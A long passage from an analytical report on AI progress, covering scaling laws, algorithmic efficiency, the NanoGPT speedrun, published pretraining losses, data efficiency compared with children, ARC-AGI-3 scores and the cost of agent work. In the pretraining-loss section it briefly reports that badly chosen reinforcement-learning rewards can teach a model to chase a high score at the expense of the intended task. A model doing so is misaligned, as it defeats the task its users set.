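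DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.974. We can lower this by increasing the computation or by finding a method that gets the same result from less of it:

| Change | Computation (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 |
| Ten times the computation | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.921 |
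| A method ten times as efficient | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.921 |
| Both | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.886 |

The calculation divides extra computation equally between a larger network and more data. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the loss above *E*, so the first lowers the loss by 0.053 and the second by 0.035. The table also shows why we can't tell from a model's loss whether it is larger or better designed unless we know how much computation its developers used.

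Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind network, entirely because DeepMind divided a similar amount of computation better between network size and training text. Gopher was four times as large but trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher. By the formula, a model with Gopher's proportions would have needed about twice Chinchilla's computation to match its loss. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run because it was smaller.

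### Dividing the credit

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of larger size and better design across the whole field. They fitted a scaling law, in which methods became more efficient over time, to more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, methods become almost three times as efficient each year.

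Even so, they attributed 60 to 95% of the performance improvement to growth in computation. Developers were improving their methods quickly but enlarging their training runs even faster. The range is wide partly because a model from 2022 usually had both better methods and far more computation than one from 2016, and statistics alone can't fully separate their effects.

Experiments can measure how much better design has contributed, at least on a small scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that together these accounted for less than a factor of ten. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of ten, which left most of the 22,000-fold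 gain unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain by comparing two kinds of network at several sizes. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. Nearly all later models are transformers, which can compare each token with all the earlier tokens. The transformer's advantage grew as the networks got larger. When the researchers extrapolated this trend to the largest training runs, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the change to transformers.

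The gain from a new method can depend on scale. Suppose the loss above *E* falls in proportion to *C*^−0.15 with an old method and *C*^−0.18 with a new one, where *C* is the amount of computation used, and the two methods perform equally well at some small value of *C*. With ten times that much computation, the old method would need 1.6 times as much as the new one to match it. With 100,000 times that much, it would need ten times as much. A researcher who tested both methods only on a small computer might see no reason to switch.

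Gains of this kind can't be divided naturally between size and design, because transformers would have been a modest improvement without larger computers, and larger computers would have achieved much less without transformers. The estimate rests on a long extrapolation, since Gundlach and colleagues ran their own experiments at a tiny fraction of the scale of leading models. But it helps explain why efficiency has improved more slowly for small models. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reports two analyses of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 had fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 per year, whereas Ho and Besiroglu's trend would give 2.8.

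### The NanoGPT speedrun

The public contest to train a small language model quickly, which produced the Muon method, comes closer than any of these studies to measuring design alone. Every entrant must reach a loss of 3.28 on the same kind of web text using eight H100 chips, so nobody can win by buying more hardware. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. By the 82nd record, the speedup had reached a factor of 33, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

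METR classified each of the first 77 records with the help of an AI model. Most of the speedup came from fairly ordinary engineering. Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate multiplied the speed by about 21, while deeper ideas such as Muon multiplied it by only about 1.5. One contributor, for example, made training 30% faster largely by switching to a newly released software library. Better design in this contest mostly meant many competent changes whose speedups multiplied together.

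Where the ideas came from matters more for judging how quickly design can improve. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software gave a 6.7-fold gain, adaptations of existing ideas gave a 3.0-fold gain, and ideas that originated in the contest gave a 1.6-fold gain. The early entrants were mainly updating an old training program, so the 31-fold gain in under two years greatly overstates how fast people were discovering new methods. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, came from an original invention, compared with a third of the later records.

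Progress didn't obviously get harder either. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind recent records. Both methods suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, with no clear increase over time, which surprised METR. At that rate, halving the training time again would take about 69 improvements and 1,100 hours. METR considers these estimates highly uncertain, but if contributors were running out of ideas, as Thorstad's argument about research would suggest, we would expect the hours per improvement to rise.

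The contest measures time, so a program can improve its time by doing less arithmetic or by doing it faster. According to one of the analyses METR cites, the time needed to train GPT-2 on fixed hardware has fallen by a factor of 707 since 2019. If programs used FLOP 1.6 to 1.7 times more efficiently each year, that would account for a factor of only about 27 to 41 over seven years. The remaining factor of roughly 20 would come from keeping the chips busier and using less precise arithmetic. Doing less arithmetic and doing it faster both save money and count as better design, but only doing less reduces the computation that a scaling law measures.

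A model with 124 million weights is also thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. Some speedrun methods may be useless in large models, and the contest could miss others that help only large models, as the comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggests. At least one of its ideas, Muon, did transfer to very large models, since the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. METR has also tested AI agents on the contest, and they made only modest gains.

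### When the largest models stopped growing

In 2024, developers of leading models also began getting better results without making their networks larger. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed its largest earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, on several tests, and Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published by Understanding AI in December 2024, described this pattern and reported that Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

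Developers can use a large model to improve a small one, so the success of the smaller models is not clearly due to better design. Analysts at SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had trained a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it private, and used it to produce training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied in January 2025 that any larger model had been involved in training Sonnet. Whether or not Anthropic did this, the practice is common. A small model that learned from a large one is efficient to run, but its price and size don't show how much computation went into it.

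OpenAI tried a much larger network with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but many users found it disappointing. GPT-5, which followed that summer, used less pretraining computation, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains.

Capabilities still kept improving. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, began rising 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning after pretraining.

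Reasoning models have improved through both better design and greater scale. Their training method is new, but it uses additional computation, and so does every extra step the model writes. A model that writes ten times as many tokens to answer a question uses about ten times as much computation. An analysis that considers only the size of the network would attribute all of this improvement to better design.

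Whether AI progress appears to have accelerated can depend on the test conditions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found no acceleration on one of them, WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on working under such limits.

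### The pretraining losses of 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the previously private pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses, which it calls log-perplexity, on a collection of the company's own code that is kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began producing major results in mathematics about 0.76. From GPT-3.5 to the recent model, the probability assigned to a typical next token rose from about 37% to 47%. These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

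In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Loss would take nearly seven years to fall from 0.91 to 0.76 at the earlier rate and about one year at the later.

Part of the contrast comes from how little loss changed before 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that it hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. He also cautions that the published losses may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, which it made when it introduced GPT-4o.

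Such a change can hide an improvement. Suppose a file contains 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 900. If a new system divides the same file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will have an average loss of 1.00 and look worse. This could make the graph flatter before 2026 than it should be, but it could not explain the later fall if the newer models all use the same tokens. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact, and that OpenAI has acknowledged that its test data is small.

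If the fall is real, it could be due to larger training runs or better methods. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and computation, without saying how much each contributed, and in smaller part to AI doing the research. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026) argues that this ordinary explanation should be the starting assumption. OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years, so it had unused computation available when it solved that problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that applies two years of delayed improvements together will show a sudden acceleration, which may not last.

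We can't calculate the size of the improvement either, because nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible on OpenAI's code. Suppose, as in the formula above, that each tenfold increase in effective computation removes a third of the loss above that minimum. Effective computation here means the actual computation multiplied by any gain in efficiency. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 could then require very different amounts:

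| Lowest possible loss | Increase in effective computation |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 times |
| 0.50 | 11 times |
| 0.60 | 34 times |
| 0.65 | 100 times |

A larger data center alone would be enough for a fourfold increase, but a hundredfold increase in less than a year would be hard to achieve without much better methods. The calculation is even less certain because the rate for OpenAI's code may differ from the rate for Chinchilla's text. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how much computation it used for each model.

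Microsoft has tested one of its own models, MAI-2 Base, on the same data, divided into tokens in the same way. The model had a loss of 0.819, which Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said was close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' results are therefore comparable, but we can't say whose methods are better without knowing how much computation each company used for its model.

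### What pretraining loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's losses in response and explained why he considers the measure incomplete. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Pachocki acknowledges the same limitation. But Kaplan's figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show how large the omission is. They compare loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

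| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (a reasoning model) | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (a reasoning model) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 scored 22 points apart, although their losses differ by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points less than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

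Kaplan was mainly objecting to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree to stop at certain losses until they can monitor their models better. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Developers could also game the measure, and a limit might push them toward more reinforcement learning, where badly chosen rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score at the expense of the intended task. His most important point for our question is that models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in ability. A lower loss still reflects something about how well the network predicts text, and Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

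Loss and capability have not accelerated at the same time. The Epoch index sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's losses were nearly flat. In 2026, OpenAI's losses fell sharply, but the Epoch index and another capability index stayed on their earlier trends. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers proposed on December 5 that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could be better at predicting one token but gain less from working through a problem at length, so its final score would rise less than its loss suggests. METR presents this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual research.

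Figures for each model's training computation would be more useful here than another performance measure, and Anthropic has released a few. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Unless all of Anthropic's strongest models are among the exceptions, the company has made considerable progress without using the largest training runs.

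METR reached a similar conclusion after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarizes METR's findings (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). As of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speedup came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public report. The AI doing this research needs computing power to run, so Anthropic is also using computation to find better designs.

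## Do machines learn as much as people from the same experience?

Larger training runs need more text as well as more computation, and language models now train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Alibaba reported that its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. Someone listening to speech day and night at 150 words per minute would need about 340,000 years to hear that many words.

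Children hear far fewer words than language models are trained on. In all-day recordings of American families that Gilkerson and colleagues published in 2017, adults spoke about 12,300 words near the child on an average day, or 4.5 million a year. The organizers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, use a higher estimate of up to 100 million words by about age 13.

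| Person | Words heard or read | Qwen3's text as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 | 22 million | 1.2 million times |
| Child of 13, BabyLM's figure | 100 million | 270,000 times |
| Adult of 40 who reads a lot | 500 million | 54,000 times |

The last row assumes that the adult has heard 4.5 million words a year since birth and read for two hours a day for 30 years.

The model therefore gets roughly 100,000 to a million times as much language as the child. Data efficiency compares how much experience two learners need to reach the same level of skill, so this gap doesn't make the child a million times as data-efficient. Qwen3 can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which no five-year-old can do. A fair comparison has to hold either the skill or the experience fixed.

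### What a child has besides words

Children also see, touch and move things. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated how much data reaches a child through the eyes. The two optic nerves have about two million fibers, and he assumes each carries about one byte per second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which gives roughly 115 terabytes. Qwen3's training text, at about four bytes per token, comes to 144 terabytes. By this estimate, the child and the model have received similar amounts of data.

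Bytes are a crude measure, though, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of those 115 terabytes repeat what the child has just seen. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, but some start a little late. So sight can't be the main reason children need so few words to learn a language, even if it teaches them a lot about the physical world.

Another objection is that a child does not start from nothing. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* attributes much of the difference in data to evolution. Animals inherit instructions for building circuits that can do complicated things with little or no experience. Those instructions have to fit in the genome, a limit the article calls the "genomic bottleneck". Qwen3's training text takes up almost 200,000 times as much space as the whole genome, so evolution could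 have given children good ways of learning, but not a library of facts.

If so, pretraining has to supply what people get from both evolution and childhood, and we should compare a person with a pretrained model. Such a model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

In 2024, Google ran a test that came close to giving a machine and a person the same experience to learn from. Its Gemini 1.5 Pro model and a person who did not know Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers that hardly appears online, worked from the same grammar book, word list and few hundred example sentences. Gemini did nearly as well as the person when translating into Kalamang, scoring 5.5 to the person's 5.6 on a six-point scale. It did clearly worse when translating from Kalamang into English, scoring 4.1 to the person's 5.5. Only one person took part.

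### Training on a child's ration of words

BabyLM is a contest that limits experience from the start, with entrants training models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a smaller version. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the contest has a scientific purpose as well as the practical aim of finding training methods that need less data. Many of the contest's tests concern grammar. For example, a model might read "the keys to the cabinet are rusty" and "the keys to the cabinet is rusty", and it passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

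On the contest's own measures, the 2023 winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from easy to hard, mostly without success. The best entry in 2024 was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. Another part of that year's contest let models learn from images as well as text, but no entry there beat the organizers' baseline. Entries that used more computation tended to score higher, partly because a model can go over the same text many times. For 2025, the organizers limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

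These results suggest that a machine can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, though not quite from the same words. Only 39% of the text in the first contest resembled what children encounter, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. The contest used only English until *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Grammar is also only part of what a 13-year-old has learned, and none of these small models can hold a conversation or reason through a problem as a teenager can.

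AI companies have their own reason to study this problem, because their computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha, Liang and Hashimoto asked how well a model could do with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of text, about as much language as a teenager has encountered. Repeating the text and enlarging the network soon stopped helping, because the network began to memorize the text. They got further by penalizing large weights about 30 times as heavily as usual, which discourages memorizing, and by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. They estimated that, with unlimited computation, this combination would need about a fifth as much data as the usual approach to perform equally well.

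A fivefold saving is less than one order of magnitude, so most of the difference in the table remains. But it shows that developers can replace some data with computation, and this has since worked much better when models learn a new task.

### Unfamiliar games

In March 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that a system must play without being told the rules or the goal. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can use up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help, and they contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels combine rules that the player should have discovered in earlier ones.

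The score depends on how few actions the system takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system completes it in *a*, it earns

(*h*/*a*)²

of the credit for that level. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. One that needs five times as many earns 4%, and the official test stops it there. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can offset weaker levels but can't make up for unfinished ones.

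Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two and never finishes the last. It scores (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or about 32%. A system that completed all five levels with twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%.

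Only moves in the game count as actions. A system can reason for hours between moves at no penalty, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and the score also leaves out everything that happened in training. The test therefore measures design quality by how efficiently a system uses its experience of the game. The foundation intended the number of actions to represent data, time, computation and risk together, but this number is a poor measure of computation because a system can use fewer actions by computing more.

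The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public whom the foundation did not select for puzzle skill. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished, so its claim that humans can solve every game means that some people can. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The average participant would score below 100%, because some people fail to finish and half of those who complete a level do no better than the median.

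### From under 1% to 100%

When the foundation released the games, the best model it tested, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By November, several models were close to the maximum on one of two setups. On the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other setup, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the record gets too long.

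| Model | Released | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures are ARC Prize's. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports several of them, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists each model's best.

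OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder explained that the setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again from its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without special settings was the fair way to compare companies.

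The standard setup is better for comparing one company's model with another's, but the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing a machine with a person, because the human players did not forget their thoughts after every move.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup but never fell below 96.7% on the adapted one. The network was the same in every run, so much of what looked like poor learning was poor memory. But even with preserved reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored well below what GPT-6 Astra reached about a month later, so the newer model must also have been better at working out the games.

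GPT-6 Astra finished the levels, and on the adapted setup at maximum effort it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of them, and on average about half as many. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even after learning to win. It now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing: once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

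The model's notes partly show how it uses fewer actions. It recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact code of its own, such as a line giving the turn number and the player's coordinates and direction, and used these notes to plan sequences of moves. In a separate test that let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked the program's predictions against what happened on the screen. It could then test plans in its own copy of the game without using actions in the real one. The human players had no such tools, so this test is weaker evidence about whether machines learn as much as people from the same experience, but it clearly shows the model using computation in place of experience.

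A skeptic could answer that the models had already trained on similar problems. Developers can generate millions of puzzles that resemble a test and train a model on the solutions, which makes the test much less unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that this happened with two earlier ARC tests, which used still puzzles. Gemini 3, for example, correctly stated which number stood for which color, although it hadn't been given this information. The foundation kept 110 of the new games private and made them different from the public ones, but it can't stop developers from training on games of the same general kind. OpenAI says its two settings do not target ARC-AGI-3, but this describes the setup, not the training data.

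The comparison would still be meaningful if the model had some practice, since many of the human players presumably grew up with video games, but that practice would limit what the scores show. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is good evidence that a heavily trained model can learn a new game from as little experience as a person, or less. Its 70.3% shows that it still does considerably worse when it has to decide for itself what to remember. Neither score measures how much data the model needed before it could learn this way.

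Systems without a leading company's resources have also improved. In the foundation's 2026 competition, where programs had to run offline, the best entry scored 72.56% on the private ARC-AGI-3 games. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the runner-up's announcement, puts second place 1.4 points behind. People designed those entries for the test, so part of their score reflects what the designers had learned. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million weights that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24% on a private set for the winner of the 2025 competition. That model was trained from scratch, so learning a rule from a few examples does not always require training on trillions of words first.

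### One education for millions of workers

A model that needs 270,000 times as many words as a teenager may still cost little per copy, because its developer pays for training only once. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a model on 27 trillion words and then runs 10 million copies. Each copy's share is $100 and 2.7 million words, which is about what a child hears in seven months. Raising an American child to 18 costs around $250,000, so in this example training costs less per copy than raising a child once the company runs more than 4,000 copies.

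People stay useful for longer than models do. If the company replaces its model every six months, each copy's education costs $200 per year of work. A person's $250,000 education, spread over 40 years of work, costs $6,250 per year. The two yearly costs would be equal if the company had 320,000 copies, and it has 10 million. Inefficient pretraining therefore need not make a machine uneconomical, although these figures exclude the cost of running the copies.

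The calculation works only for skills that all the copies need. Suppose a machine has to see the results of 10,000 decisions to learn a job, and a person has to see 100. A large call center could supply 10,000 in a day, and every copy could use what the model learned from them. A company's board might make only 20 major decisions a year. At that rate, a person would need five years to learn the job and the machine would need 500. Records from other companies could help, but only if those companies were willing to share them and their circumstances were similar enough.

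### Jobs with little data

This is the basis of the best argument that data efficiency matters. Kokotajlo sketched the argument in his essay on birds and airplanes, inspired by Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2020 forecast of AI. In this argument, AI could drive trucks or answer customers' calls, because those jobs produce plenty of data, but that would not transform the world. To do that, AI would have to manage corporations, lead armies, design new chips or develop the theory of AI. A slow learner would make many serious mistakes in such a job, and by the time it had enough experience, the world would have changed and made its skills out of date.

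The argument also needs a reason to think machines will remain slow learners. Researchers had been trying for decades to make AI as data-efficient as people. Larger networks do learn more from each example, but on this argument they would still learn less than people do even after growing by a few orders of magnitude. A computer could search for better learning methods, but evolution's search took so long that a few orders of magnitude more computation probably would not be enough. There is also no obvious reason why efficient learning should require a brain-sized network, so if decades of work on small networks had not produced it, another decade of work on large ones probably would not either. The conclusion was that human-level data efficiency was at least decades away.

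Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had not checked its claims, and some of them seemed false to him. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have made equally plausible but wrong arguments about birds' energy efficiency and flight control.

The results of 2026 are strong evidence against the forecast of decades, at least for learning within a single session. Developers kept pretraining models on trillions of words, far more than a child hears, but after they added reinforcement learning, the models could learn some new tasks quickly. A model can need huge amounts of data in training and still learn a new task from little data afterward, so the argument is wrong to treat data efficiency as one property that a machine either has or lacks.

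Machines can also suit jobs that offer little data, such as research mathematics. Nobody can give a model examples of solutions to an unsolved problem. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. A machine can make up for the missing examples by trying many approaches and checking each one, and a failed attempt wastes only computation.

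That doesn't help much with leading an army, where nobody can check the plan beforehand and a failed attempt gets people killed. The games of ARC-AGI-3 are much more forgiving. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and some let the player undo a move. ARC Prize itself says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the model's results were impressive but expected it to fail often on open-ended tasks and do best where answers can be verified.

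Early reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra fit his prediction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. At Every, a 30-person company that tries new models on its own work, nobody on the team loved it. Others quoted by Mowshowitz liked it very much, mostly for mathematics, science and finding errors in programs. These are informal opinions from people who chose to give them. But a particular employer's wishes are a good example of something with little data, since the employer may explain them only once and not very clearly.

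The evidence from AI research, which is on the argument's own list, is mixed. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering but bad at choosing among their ideas. But METR's best guess is that Anthropic's own AI caused most of the company's recent speedup. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Machines can apparently speed up AI research a great deal before they learn the part with the least data, as long as people still do that part.

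The claim that machines' skills will go out of date has held up better. A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so anything it learns on the job has to fit into its notes or the text it can consider at once. Developers have extended both. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes through long programming projects and search its earlier work. It also scored 96.3% on a test of finding particular passages in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or what a child hears in two months. But a manager with 20 years in a company has far more experience to draw on, and much of it was never written down, so a machine can't search it.

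## What does machine work cost, set against a person's?

If a machine and a person can do the same job, an employer will compare what each costs. A machine that draws 10,000 times as much power as a 20-watt brain uses 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. That is slightly less than the median American wage and far less than the $150 an hour that METR uses as the wage of a junior AI researcher.

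Electricity is only a small part of the price of computing, because someone also has to buy, house and eventually replace the chips. Cannell estimates that renting a kilowatt's worth of the chips large companies use costs about $20,000 a year, or $2.28 an hour. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity is about 4% of that.

| Power use compared with a brain | Power | Electricity per hour | Rented computing per hour |
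|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2 kW | $0.20 | $4.60 |
| 10,000 times | 200 kW | $20 | $460 |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 MW | $2,000 | $46,000 |

If the machine gets as much done in an hour as the researcher, it could use 75,000 times the brain's power before its electricity alone cost $150 an hour. Including the cost of chips lowers the limit to about 3,300 times. A machine using 10,000 times the brain's power would therefore be too expensive for this job, mainly because of the number of chips it would need.

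Most customers pay for AI by the token. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. An agent that read a million tokens and wrote 50,000 to do an hour of a person's work would cost $10. That is much less than $150, but the customer pays it whether or not the work is usable.

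### The cost of an accepted result

Let *r* be the cost of running an agent once on a task, *c* the cost of checking what it produces, and *p* the probability that the result is good enough to accept. If the customer keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, it takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so

cost per accepted result = (*r* + *c*) / *p*.

A review of capability measures by METR describes a similar formula from Erol and colleagues (2025), who call the result the "cost-of-pass" and divide the cost of an attempt by its probability of success. Adding the cost of checking can change the answer a great deal. Take a job that a person does in an hour for $150, and an agent that costs $5 per attempt:

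| Agent's success rate | Automatic check, free | 15-minute check, $37.50 | 45-minute check, $112.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $6 | $47 | $131 |
| 50% | $10 | $85 | $235 |
| 20% | $25 | $213 | $588 |

If checking the agent's work is free, the agent is cheaper than the person even if it fails four times out of five. If each check takes 15 minutes, the agent becomes more expensive once its success rate falls below about 28%, although it still costs only $5 to run. If a person charges *H* for the job, the agent is cheaper only when its success rate *p* is greater than (*r* + *c*)/*H*, where *r* is the cost of running it and *c* is the cost of checking its work. Even an agent that cost nothing to run would be more expensive than the person if *p* were less than *c*/*H*.

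A fair comparison also counts the person's mistakes. If the employer spends the same 15 minutes checking the person's work and accepts it 95% of the time, each accepted result costs $197, and the agent is cheaper if it succeeds more than about 22% of the time.

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, but a model often fails repeatedly on one task and rarely on others. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 58 of 63 runs for $75, or $1.29 per solved run. Claude Opus 5 also solved 58, for $120, and Claude Fable 5 solved 57 for $146. The 63 runs covered 21 tasks, and Fable 5.1 passed 20 of them at least once. If each task had three runs, three of Fable 5.1's five failures came from the one task it never solved, and paying for a fourth attempt at that task would probably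 have been a waste.

An employer can avoid that waste by trying the agent once and giving the job to a person if it fails. The expected cost is then *r* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*, which is less than *H* under the same condition as before. With a 15-minute check and a 50% success rate, the job costs $117.50 on average.

Checkers also miss mistakes. In the same example, suppose the checker accepts one in ten bad results, and each of these costs $1,000 to fix later. For every 100 attempts, the employer then accepts 50 good results and 5 bad ones. Running and checking cost $77 per accepted result and the mistakes add $91, so the total is $168 and the person is cheaper again.

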